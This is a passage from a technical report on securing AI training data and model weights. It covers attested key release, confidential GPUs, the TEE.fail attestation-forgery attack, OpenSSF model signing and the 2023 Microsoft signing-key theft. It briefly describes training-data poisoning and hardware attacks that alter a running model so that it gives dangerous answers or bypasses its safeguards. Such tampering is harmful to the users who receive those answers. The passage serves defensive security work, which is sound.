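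A limit on decryption calls can slow the thief down, and AWS accepts requests to lower a quota. If the text-training job with 1-megabyte objects had its own account and a limit of 50 calls a second, unwrapping all 100 million keys would take 23 days. With 1-gigabyte shards, the same limit would delay the thief by only 33 minutes. Small files take longer to steal this way because each one needs its own decryption call, which also makes them slower to process.

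### Releasing a key only to a machine that proves what it runs

Attested key release checks the caller's identity, as an ordinary key policy does, but also checks the machine, so a stolen identity can't obtain the key on a computer the developer has not approved. It depends on confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and blocks the host server's software from accessing it. The processor can also sign an attestation that covers the virtual machine and how it started. AMD's version of the technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel's newer one is TDX.

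Microsoft calls its service secure key release, and offers it with both Azure Managed HSM and the premium version of Azure Key Vault. Microsoft gives a full example with an AMD machine:

1. The developer creates a key in the HSM, marks it as exportable and attaches a release policy.
2. The confidential virtual machine starts. It has a temporary pair of RSA keys, and the private half stays inside it.
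3. Software in the machine collects the processor's attestation and sends it to Microsoft Azure Attestation, a checking service.
4. If the evidence is good, the service returns a signed token that describes the machine and contains its temporary public key. The token is valid for eight hours.
5. The machine sends this token to Key Vault, together with a login token for its own identity.
6. Key Vault checks that the identity has permission to release the key and that the machine's description meets the policy.
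7. Key Vault encrypts the key with the machine's temporary public key and sends it. Only that machine can decrypt it.

A thief who copied the attestation token could not read the released key, because Key Vault would encrypt it for the original machine. The identity in the example has permission only to release the key, not to delete it or change its policy.

The policy determines how much the check proves. Microsoft's sample has three conditions: the token must come from a particular attestation service, the machine must use SEV-SNP, and Azure must consider it a compliant confidential machine. None of these covers the software that will use the key, so an intruder who could start a different program on a confidential machine with the right identity would also receive the key. A stricter policy could use other details in the token, such as whether secure boot is on and debugging is off.

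The policy can only test whether two values are equal, so a developer cannot write "this firmware version or later" and has to list each acceptable version. The developer should also check who can edit the policy. Microsoft's sample output shows the policy as changeable, so an administrator with enough access could weaken it later.

Secure key release also gives up the main advantage of an HSM, because it puts a copy of the wrapping key in the virtual machine's memory. The machine can then unwrap all 100 million data keys without further calls or a quota. But an intruder who gets into the machine can take the wrapping key and decrypt the whole dataset elsewhere, and the vault's log won't have an entry for each shard. With AWS KMS, the intruder would have to request every data key. Using a separate wrapping key for each dataset or job limits the loss.

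The arrangement also requires trusting Microsoft. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* rules out other companies' attestation services, so Microsoft hosts the machine, checks the attestation evidence and runs the vault. The arrangement can stop a single rogue administrator of the host servers, but it is much weaker protection against Microsoft acting as a company, whether by choice or under a court order.

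AWS has a similar check for Nitro Enclaves, its isolated virtual machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the enclaves have no encrypted memory and do not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. The review still describes them as the simplest to verify, because one signature from AWS covers both the software and the place where it runs.

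### Bringing the GPU inside

A confidential virtual machine does not protect training data once it reaches an ordinary GPU. Azure therefore offers machines that combine an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in one protected environment. Data stays encrypted as it moves between the two, and the host server cannot read the GPU's memory.

The GPU produces its own attestation, but Microsoft's sample release policy tests only the virtual machine and does not require a GPU. A developer who used the policy unchanged could release the key to a machine whose GPU protections were off. To prevent this, the startup software would have to check the GPU's attestation first and request the key only if it passed.

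NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* combines both checks. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number, and the machine returns evidence from the processor, the GPU and the software, all tied to that number so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The verifier compares the evidence with approved values, and a key broker releases the key only if everything matches. NVIDIA wrote this for companies that run their models on a customer's servers, but the same steps would work for a training set.

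NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* stresses that every program that handles plaintext must run inside the protected environment. For training, that includes the data loader, the program that saves checkpoints and any logging tool that records samples of the data. If one of them runs on an ordinary server, the data is exposed there even if the GPU passes attestation. Attestation also provides evidence only about the software that started, and an intruder may still exploit a flaw in approved software to take it over afterwards.

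The Azure machines are too small to train a frontier model. Each has one H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory, according to Microsoft, so a model with a trillion parameters would need 22 of them just to hold its weights. Microsoft's *General Availability* recommends the machines for running models and fine-tuning or training small and medium-sized ones.

Newer hardware protects larger groups of GPUs. StorageReview (2026) describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including its NVLink connections. A large training run uses many racks, so it would also need encryption on the back-end network between them. The key-release policy would also be more complicated, because it would have to cover every machine in the job and every replacement for a failed one.

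### TEE.fail and forged attestations

Attested key release fails if an attacker can forge the attestation. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, LLC demonstrated such a forgery with an attack they called TEE.fail. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area that confidential computing creates. The researchers attached a device to a server's memory and observed the encrypted traffic between it and the processor.

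The attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attack works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the previous generation.

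These processors are vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this flaw, but it could protect far less memory. The researchers used patterns in the encrypted data to recover a key that Intel processors use to authenticate attestations. They could then sign false statements that a machine was genuine, fully updated and protected. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while appearing to have it.

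A key service could accept such a statement and send the attacker the wrapping key for the training set. The attacker would not need access to the developer's own servers, because they could use one compromised processor, perhaps bought for the purpose, to vouch for a fake machine anywhere.

Azure's confidential GPU machines are less directly exposed to this. They use AMD processors, and the key the researchers recovered from AMD belonged to a program inside the protected machine, not to AMD's attestation system. The Ritual engineer's review adds that Azure's attestation includes evidence that a machine is running in Azure, which a server elsewhere would lack. More serious threats would be someone with physical access inside an Azure data centre, or an attack on a smaller GPU cloud if the developer's key service accepted any valid Intel attestation without checking the machine's location.

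### Whether physical attacks count

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. Both companies expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware.

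The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects this defence. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". His complaint has some force, given the marketing. In a post about Azure's confidential GPUs, Microsoft describes model weights as "designed to be inaccessible" to the infrastructure operator, the party with the easiest physical access.

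These processors still provide much of their intended protection. TEE.fail requires physical access to the server, so it doesn't help an intruder who controls only the host's software, as most do. Large data centres have guards, cameras and locked racks, and fitting a device to a running server unnoticed would be difficult. When the attack became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no known use of it outside the laboratory. But a developer that wants protection from the data centre's own staff, or from a state that can recruit them, should not rely on these processors.

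### Fixes in 2026

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update could not change the memory encryption, so the affected processors will have this weakness for as long as they last. Intel says an optional integrity mode on some of its newer processors gives extra protection against attacks such as Battering RAM, which redirect memory traffic. TEE.fail, however, only has to observe the traffic.

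The practical fixes try to establish where a machine is and who owns it. One is for the key service to release keys only to machines whose hardware identifiers are on a list of approved processors, even if another machine's attestation looks valid. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects were adopting such lists or checks on location. An AI developer that rents or owns a whole cluster is well placed to do the same, since it can record every processor when the servers arrive.

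Intel is working on a standard version of this idea. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A release policy could require that statement along with the usual attestation, which would shut out a processor that an attacker had bought, but not a dishonest employee of the named owner.

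The proposal was still a draft in July 2026. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Intel had not yet released the tools to use it, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology in Azure's confidential H100 machines.

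## Signing NVIDIA's published models with the OpenSSF format

Customers who download a developer's published weights need a way to check that the files are the ones it released. The weights don't need to be encrypted, because the developer wants people to copy them. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer such signatures.

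The signatures use the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, named after the Open Source Security Foundation. Engineers from NVIDIA, Google and the security company HiddenLayer presented the format in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA helped design it and had started signing models a few months earlier.

### The manifest

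The weights of a model with 700 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for one convenient file. Hugging Face recommends files of around 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The checkpoint would then consist of 70 weight files and a few small ones.

Signing starts with a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened, and the last column, added for explanation, would not be in the manifest.

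| Path | SHA-256 hash | What the file does |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7f3a…c41e | Describes the model's structure |
| tokenizer.json | 02bd…9a67 | Divides text into tokens |
| weights-01-of-70.safetensors | e81c…5d03 | Holds the first 20 GB of weights |
| weights-02-of-70.safetensors | 4490…b7f2 | Holds the next 20 GB |

The small files need protection too, because someone who changed the tokenizer could make the model misbehave without altering its weights. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could also combine genuine files from different versions. A single signature over the whole list of files prevents this. In a test by Red Hat, deleting config.json from a signed model made verification fail.

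Software can also hash the list of hashes. The resulting root hash identifies the whole model in 32 bytes, so people can refer to an exact version in approvals and other records.

The signing tool leaves out Git's own files, and a publisher can exclude others, such as a README. An attacker can change an excluded file without invalidating the signature, so publishers should never exclude a file that the model's software loads or runs.

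### Hashing 1.4 terabytes

The main open-source tool for OMS comes from Sigstore, a project that provides software and services for signing. According to the tool's *model_signing.hashing* documentation, hashing is likely to be the slowest step because the computer has to read every byte of the model.

If one worker, such as a single processor core, hashes 2 gigabytes a second, it needs 700 seconds to hash 1.4 terabytes. Splitting the work evenly among 64 workers cuts this to about 11 seconds.

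The way the tool divides the files determines how evenly the workers can share the hashing. By default, it hashes each file whole. With 70 files of 20 gigabytes, 64 workers would finish the first 64 files in 10 seconds and need another 10 for the remaining six. If the tool instead divided the files into 1-gigabyte shards, the workers would hash all 1,400 shards in 22 rounds of half a second, or 11 seconds. The manifest would be longer, but still well under a megabyte.

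Storage speed can also limit hashing. Together, the 64 workers would read 128 gigabytes a second. If the storage delivers only 10 gigabytes a second, hashing takes 140 seconds however many workers there are.

### From the manifest to the HSM

OMS packs the manifest in three layers. The innermost is an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software, which contains the paths and hashes. A DSSE envelope holds this statement and the signature. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs, such as a public key or certificate. The publisher places the resulting single small file, usually named model.sig, beside the model. This is called a detached signature because the model's own files do not change.

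Li's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025) reproduces the signing code, which combines the statement with a label for its type and signs the result with ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. ECDSA works on a hash of its input, and for P-256, a common key type, that hash is 32 bytes long. An HSM can therefore sign a 1.4-terabyte model without receiving any of the weights.

The tool connects to the HSM through PKCS #11, a standard interface between programs and cryptographic devices, which has known weaknesses. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user supplies an address that identifies the device's driver, the device and the key. The tool hashes the model, builds the statement and then has the device sign it.

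The device usually requires a PIN, which the user can put in the address or in a file. An intruder with full control of the release server could probably read the PIN in either place and use it to request signatures.

### Checks before signing

Neither the HSM nor the Sigstore tool checks whether anyone has approved a model. A developer needs a separate signing service that checks for approval, and should let only this service use the HSM.

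The signing service should require approval from at least two people. They should approve the model's root hash rather than a name such as "version 2", because someone could replace the files under that name after the approval. The service should then read the files itself, recompute the root hash and compare it with the approved one. If it accepted a digest from the program requesting the signature, an intruder who controlled that program could have any file signed.

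The service also needs evidence of where the files came from. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, explains that an OMS signature covers a model's integrity and authenticity, while a separate record in the SLSA format describes how the model was built. The signing service can check that this record has the training system's signature and contains the same hash. If engineers compress or convert the model after training, its hash changes, so each of those steps needs a record that links the old hash to the new one.

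*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. The paper also describes signing again at publication as worthwhile. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, after it has optimised and packaged the model. The company may well check the earlier steps internally, but the published signature is not evidence of those checks.

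These checks still depend on an uncompromised training system. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, intruders altered the company's software while it was being built, and SolarWinds signed the result with its own key. The coalition incorrectly cites this attack as an example of leaked signing keys. Keeping the key in an HSM would not have helped, and a check of the build record might also have passed, because the files did come from the expected build system.

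### Three ways to hold the signing identity

A signature is useful only if customers can connect it to the publisher. OMS supports several ways to do this, and they leave the publisher with different secrets to protect:

| Method | What customers trust | Secrets that remain | After a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in an HSM | One public key | The private key and its backups; the HSM's PIN or passwords | Every customer must replace the public key |
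| Certificate under a company authority | The company's root certificate | The authority's root key; the signing key; the passwords for both | The company revokes one certificate and issues another, unless the thief has the root key |
| Keyless signing through Sigstore | A named identity, its login provider and Sigstore | Login accounts or pipeline tokens; the provider's keys; Sigstore's own keys | The company recovers the account and tells customers which signatures to reject |

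A long-lived key is the simplest of these to use and works without an internet connection. But every customer must receive the public key by a reliable route, and changing it later is slow. With a company authority, the root key signs a certificate for the release team's everyday key. The company can keep the root key offline and replace the everyday key without contacting its customers. Revoking a stolen key's certificate helps only customers whose software checks for revocations.

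Keyless signing still uses a private key, but only for a short time. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. It works as follows:

1. The signing program creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. An employee logs in with a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated pipeline proves its identity to its own provider. The provider issues a token.
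3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that connects the temporary public key to that identity.
4. The program signs the model's statement and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore records the event in a public log to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them.

The bundle includes the certificate and proof of the log entry, so customers can check the signature long after the certificate has expired. They have to specify which identity and provider they expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid Sigstore signature.

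Google (2025) points out that the average developer would not want to manage keys and replace them after a theft. Keyless signing removes that job, but attackers can steal the login instead. An intruder in a build pipeline can request a valid certificate in the company's name, and OpenAI's two exposures of signing certificates in 2026 show that pipelines are a realistic target.

Sigstore also has secret keys to protect. Its certificate authority and its log each have a signing key, and Sigstore uses a set of root keys to authenticate both. When the project created the root keys in 2021, it gave them to five people and required three of them to sign any change. A thief who had the authority's key could issue certificates for any identity. But to pass the normal checks, each false signature would also need a log entry, which the identity's real owner could discover. This protection works only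 if someone reads the log, so Sigstore advises publishers to monitor it for unexpected uses of their identity.

A company can also run its own private Sigstore service. This keeps its signing activity out of the public log and ends its dependence on Sigstore's root keys, but the company then has to protect equivalent keys itself.

For a small team, keyless signing is probably safer than keeping a private key in a file on someone's laptop. A large AI developer that already has HSMs and a security team has more reason to run its own certificate authority, because it then depends on fewer outside organisations.

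NVIDIA uses a certificate but has not disclosed where it keeps the private key or who can use it. Customers cannot tell from the signatures where the key is stored, because the same key produces equally valid signatures from an HSM or an ordinary file.

### Downloading and checking a model

NVIDIA's worked example is DashCamNet, a model for video from dashboard cameras. The customer installs the Sigstore tool and downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate. The tool then does the following:

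1. It uses the certificate to check the signature on the statement.
2. It reads the expected hashes from the statement.
3. It hashes the downloaded files.
4. It compares the two sets of hashes and reports success only if they all match.

The customer needs no secret for any of this, but has to repeat the hashing. Hashing the 1.4-terabyte model again takes another 700 seconds with one worker or 11 seconds with 64.

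Under NVIDIA's instructions, the customer downloads the certificate from the same NGC service as the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled the whole service could replace all three, and the tool would report success. The check would fail for a customer who had saved the genuine certificate earlier or obtained it by another route. NVIDIA recommends checking the hash of the verification tool before installing it, but the instructions include no similar check for the certificate.

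Signing eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor only for customers who check the signature with a certificate that the distributor could not have replaced. For everyone else, the "Signed" badge on an NGC page is only the distributor's own assurance. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore goes too far when it describes signing as completely eliminating this risk.

NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published a copy of a model, even if another company developed the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates the badge with a page for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. Whether that copy matches what Meta released depends on how carefully NVIDIA checked it.

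The coalition advises customers to verify a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files on disk in between. An operator that starts the same model on hundreds of servers may be tempted to skip the second check. With fast storage, that check would add about 11 seconds to each start of the 1.4-terabyte model.

### Unsafe models, poisoned data and altered memory

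A valid signature is no evidence that a model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that gives dangerous advice. The files can also be dangerous. Some developers still distribute models as pickles, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that customers could ban pickles even when the signature is valid.

The signature does not show that the training data were clean either. If an attacker plants harmful examples in the data and the model learns from them, the developer will unknowingly sign a poisoned model. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the IETF that Sigstore's signatures on model files cover neither the origin of the training data nor the model's outputs. A publisher could add a signed claim about its data, but customers would still have to take the publisher's word for it. Google says its guarantee to users assumes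 that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Finally, the check covers the model's files on disk but not the copy running in memory. In October 2026, NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for hardware and firmware, demonstrated an attack on the infrastructure beneath a model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes how a compromise at this level could affect a model and its reasoning while going undetected by traditional security controls. CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that the attack resulted in chatbots giving users faulty and dangerous answers. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) adds that attackers might be able to bypass a model's safeguards and spread misinformation.

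Eclypsium benefits commercially from such findings, but NVIDIA had little obvious reason to help exaggerate a weakness in AI infrastructure. A signature check could pass before such an attack and would not detect anything done to the weights afterwards.

Earlier research on a different attack, GPUHammer, shows how little an attacker may need to change. GPUHammer flips individual bits in GPU memory. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* reports that researchers used it on NVIDIA's A6000 to cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to less than 1 percent. One flip can have such a large effect because, in a common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Because the flips happen in GPU memory, the files on disk would still match their manifest.

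Hashing the weights again in memory could catch some of these changes, but an intruder who controlled the machine could falsify the result. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit flips. Detecting altered firmware requires attestation, which has the limits that TEE.fail exposed.

### Who signs and verifies in 2026

NGC remains the clearest example of a hub that routinely signs models, though NVIDIA promises signatures only for the models it publishes there. IBM signs models in its Granite family with keyless signatures. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, customers should expect a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login provider. IBM still labels the feature experimental and warns that later versions may be incompatible.

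Signing coverage is lower on the large open hubs. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicated whether an uploaded model matched what its developer had trained. Sigstore designed its tool so that both sites could check signatures when they receive a model. According to ralphbean in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, Hugging Face did not sign the models it received as of December 2025, but the OMS project planned to approach the company about it. Kaggle does not appear to have announced anything similar. Publishers can still upload their own signature files to these sites, but users then have to know that the files exist and how to check them.

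ralphbean also sketches what fuller adoption might look like. The developer signs the model and the hub adds its own signature. A customer's security team verifies both and signs its approval, a quality team adds signed test results, and the server that will run the model refuses to load it without them. This would give every organisation along the way a chance to catch a substitution. It would also give each of them a signing key or identity to protect.

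There are no public figures on how many customers verify the models they download. A company can publish a signature with little effort, but every customer who wants to check it has to install a tool and obtain the right certificate. The tool is still at an early stage. Its developers described version 1.0 as their first stable release, but the package listing for version 1.1.1 gives its status as "Alpha".

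### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could break the signatures in use today. For keys in an HSM, version 1.1.1 of the Sigstore tool accepts only the elliptic curves P-256, P-384 and P-521. Neither NVIDIA nor the OMS project appears to have announced a date for adopting the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA.

Quantum computers are a less immediate threat to signatures than to encryption. An adversary can record encrypted data today and decrypt it once quantum computers are powerful enough, but cannot forge a signature until then. Long-lived certificates are most at risk. If a machine sold in 2026 has a built-in NVIDIA certificate that cannot be replaced, it might still accept signatures from the certificate's key many years later.

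A signature from ML-DSA-65, the middle of the algorithm's three strengths, takes up 3,309 bytes, compared with about 64 for P-256, but the difference is negligible beside a 1.4-terabyte model. Publishers would not have to change their manifests, because SHA-256 should remain secure against known quantum attacks. A publisher that still trusted its old manifests could sign them again with a new key without rehashing the models.

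Upgrading the hardware and software around the signature will take longer. Few certified HSMs support the new algorithms yet, and PKCS #11 drivers and signing tools will also need to support them. For keyless signing, Sigstore would have to move its certificate authority, log and root keys to the new algorithms too.

During the change, a publisher could place both an old and a new signature beside each model, so that customers with older software could still verify it. But if a customer's software accepts either signature, an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one, so the new signature doesn't protect that customer until the software requires it.

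## Microsoft's stolen signing key, 2023

In 2023, a hacking group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The key signed login tokens, and the case involved no AI models, but the same errors could happen with a key that signs models.

The fullest account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, whose members came from government agencies and private companies, interviewed Microsoft, several victims and competing cloud companies. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

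### How one key opened other people's mailboxes

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity server checks who they are and issues a token, a short signed statement of the user's identity. The mail server checks the token's signature with Microsoft's public key and opens the mailbox. In 2023, the mail server did not check whether the identity server had issued the token, so anyone with the private key could sign a token in another user's name and get in without a password.

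Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and several sources link it to the Chinese government. By May 15, 2023, the group was using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft identified 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns.

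The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert rule its security staff had written for a mailbox-access log, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and realised only on June 26 that the tokens were signed with its own 2016 key. After Microsoft disabled the key, no genuine token could carry that signature, so any further use of the key pointed to the attackers.

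Four failures combined to cause the damage. Someone was able to copy the key, and Microsoft had left it valid for years too long. Microsoft's mail servers accepted a consumer key for business accounts, and the company could not tell from its logs how or when the key was stolen.

### The crash-dump hypothesis

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) offered an explanation that September. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of its memory for engineers to study. The dump should have left out the key, but a timing error let it in. Engineers then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's compromised account.

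Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Storm-0558 was in its corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft believes the group had earlier taken over the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login, and the group captured a login token and reused it. The intruders looked for documents about identity systems, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key.

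The crash dump explanation is conjecture. In a correction on March 12, 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found any dump containing the key. Its rules at the time did not prohibit engineers from moving such a dump, so the move "could have happened". Microsoft's "leading hypothesis" is still that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the group found it in a debugging system. The company had told the board in November 2023, four months before the correction, that its public account was wrong.

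Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and a quantum computer that broke the cryptography. For each one, a team tried to establish how the theft could have happened, whether it still could, and whether Microsoft would now detect it. This approach is sensible when the cause is unknown, but it covers only the routes that somebody thought of. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered a theft by unknown means far more serious than one with a known cause, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the route. The group may also have taken other keys.

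Microsoft therefore cannot show that it has closed the route the thief used, although it has closed many possible ones. By July 3, 2023, it had replaced its other consumer and business token-signing keys. If its services no longer accept the old keys, any stolen copies of them are useless, regardless of how the thief obtained them. Correcting the crash-dump software, however, helps only if the thief took the key from a crash dump.

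### What a non-exportable key would have changed

If Microsoft had generated the key in an HSM and marked it non-exportable, a crash dump of the signing server could not have contained it. If Microsoft's leading hypothesis is correct, the theft would then have failed.

Even if the key had been in an HSM, an intruder who controlled the signing server could have requested signatures, though only while that access lasted. The HSM also would not have helped if someone had copied the key before Microsoft put it in the device.

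HSM speed is a practical difficulty for a company with more than a billion customers. The board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at some scales. In those cases, it recommended keeping keys in an isolated system that releases them as little as possible.

### Rotation after the 2021 outage

Key rotation means regularly replacing a signing key and then withdrawing trust from the old one. Microsoft's business login system did this automatically. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff rotated its keys by hand, infrequently. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but delayed its removal. That year, a major cloud outage was linked to the manual process, and Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automated process ready to replace the manual one and no alert for keys that were too old.

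Rotation can cause an outage if some servers have not received the new public key, because they reject genuine logins. An automatic system can reduce this risk by distributing each new public key before anyone signs with the matching private key, and by accepting both the old and new keys for a short period.

If Microsoft had retired the 2016 key on schedule, it would have been out of use before the April 2021 crash and useless in 2023, whenever the theft took place. The board suggests rotating keys automatically, for example every month. With monthly rotation, a key copied in August 2021 would have stopped working by about September.

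Even monthly rotation would not stop a thief who used the key immediately or could steal each new one. The servers that check signatures also have to stop accepting the old key. By 2023, the 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it.

### A consumer key that worked for business email

A key's scope is the set of things it may sign for. Microsoft intended the 2016 key to sign only for consumer accounts, but the mail servers did not enforce that limit.

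In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business public keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. Its software library checked whether a token's signature was mathematically valid, but not whether the key was allowed to sign for that type of account. Microsoft described this second check in its documentation. When the mail systems adopted the shared list of keys in 2022, their developers assumed that the library performed both checks and did not add the second.

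With that check in place, the group could not have used this key to open mailboxes at the State or Commerce Departments, though it could still have read consumer email. An HSM would not have prevented this error.

Other cloud companies had stricter arrangements. Oracle gives each customer a separate key pair, so a stolen key exposes only that customer. Where possible, Google records every login credential it issues and checks later logins against the record. A forged credential would be missing from the record even if its signature were valid.

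### Logs that ended too soon

Microsoft could not establish how the key left its systems because it had not kept the relevant logs. The start date of the email theft is also uncertain, because standard logs went back only 30 days and the Commerce Department did not have the premium licence. Microsoft turned on the detailed logs after the intrusion, but it had not collected them for the earlier period.

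Better logs of access to the key could have shown how and when it was stolen and whether other keys were taken, though they might not have prevented the theft. The board recommends keeping such logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft has since adopted a general two-year minimum for keeping security logs.

For a long-lived key, a two-year minimum is much weaker than the board's recommendation. If Microsoft had followed a two-year rule in 2021 and deleted each log entry as soon as the rule allowed, the entries from April 2021 would have been deleted in April 2023, two months before the investigation began. With monthly rotation, the two standards are almost the same, because the board's recommendation comes to about 25 months.

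### Microsoft's repairs up to 2026

In November 2023, according to SecurityWeek, Microsoft announced a plan to move its identity-signing keys into HSMs and confidential computing, with automatic rotation and no human access. The plan became part of its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) reported that the consumer and business login systems now generated, stored and automatically rotated their token-signing keys in Azure Managed HSM.

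Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that, by April 2025, the company had also moved the consumer signing service into confidential virtual machines and was moving the business service. Microsoft does not know how the key was stolen, so it could say only that these changes help against the methods "that we suspect the actor used".

It is unclear how the work is divided between the HSMs and the virtual machines. A slide by Azure's chief technology officer (Russinovich, 2026) shows an HSM releasing secrets to a protected environment that has passed attestation. If the token-signing keys are handled this way, the virtual machine holds a working copy of each key, as with Azure's secure key release. The virtual machine's encrypted memory should keep a key out of a crash dump taken by the host server, but a dump written by the virtual machine's own operating system could still contain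 it.

Microsoft is also building HSM chips into Azure's servers, which should reduce the delay of using a separate device.

A November 2025 report gives the most detailed figures. By then, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the virtual machines that sign business logins to confidential computing, and its standard libraries checked more than 94 percent of business login tokens. It had also divided up many types of key so that each key covers less. The remaining few percent still matter because an attacker needs only one machine that exposes a key or one service that omits a check. Russinovich's 2026 slides list a token-signing service as "100% on confidential computing", which may mean that Microsoft has since finished moving those machines.

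The latest *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress, all by Microsoft's own assessment. The accompanying post, *Securing our future* (2026), gives new self-reported figures for network isolation and staff logins but none for signing keys.

### One key for every model, or a new key each year

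Suppose an AI company has four product lines and publishes ten models a year in each, for a total of 320 over eight years. It could sign them all with one key or give each product line a new key every year. The table shows what happens if a thief copies one key in the eighth year.

| | One key for everything | Yearly keys for each product line |
|---|---|---|
| Keys used over eight years | 1 | 32 |
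| What the thief can forge | Any of the company's models | Models in one product line, dated that year |
| Genuine models to sign again | Up to 320 | Up to 10 |

With yearly keys, the company can also destroy each private key at the end of its year, so only four exist at any time. It should require a separate HSM login for each key, because otherwise an intruder on one release server could request signatures from all four.

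The customer's software has to enforce these limits. If it accepts any of the company's keys for any model, it has the same flaw as Microsoft's mail servers, and a thief with one key can forge models in every product line. The company's certificates should state each key's product line and dates, and the software should check both.

The theft of a widely trusted key can also harm people the thief never targeted. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) responded to the compromise of keys at eMudhra, a company that issues certificates, by removing some of eMudhra's root certificates from its products. It scheduled the remaining ten for removal starting November 16. Genuine certificates that depend on those roots lose their default trust along with any false ones.

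Frequent rotation creates work for customers who keep their own lists of trusted certificates. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced the certificate it uses to sign software packages for .NET, its programming platform. Customers with such a list had to add the new certificate to install new packages and keep the three older ones to install older packages. An AI company with its own certificate authority can spare its customers most of this work.

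### Why old signatures need trusted timestamps

Login tokens are short-lived, so Microsoft can stop accepting an old key soon after replacing it. But a model signed in 2026 might still be in use in 2034, and customers' software would reject it, even though nothing was wrong with it, if the software rejected every signature from an expired key. Accepting expired keys without further checks would let a thief with a copy of the 2026 key sign an altered model in 2029 and date the signature 2026, because the signer chooses the date.

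A trusted timestamp solves this problem by having someone else vouch for the date:

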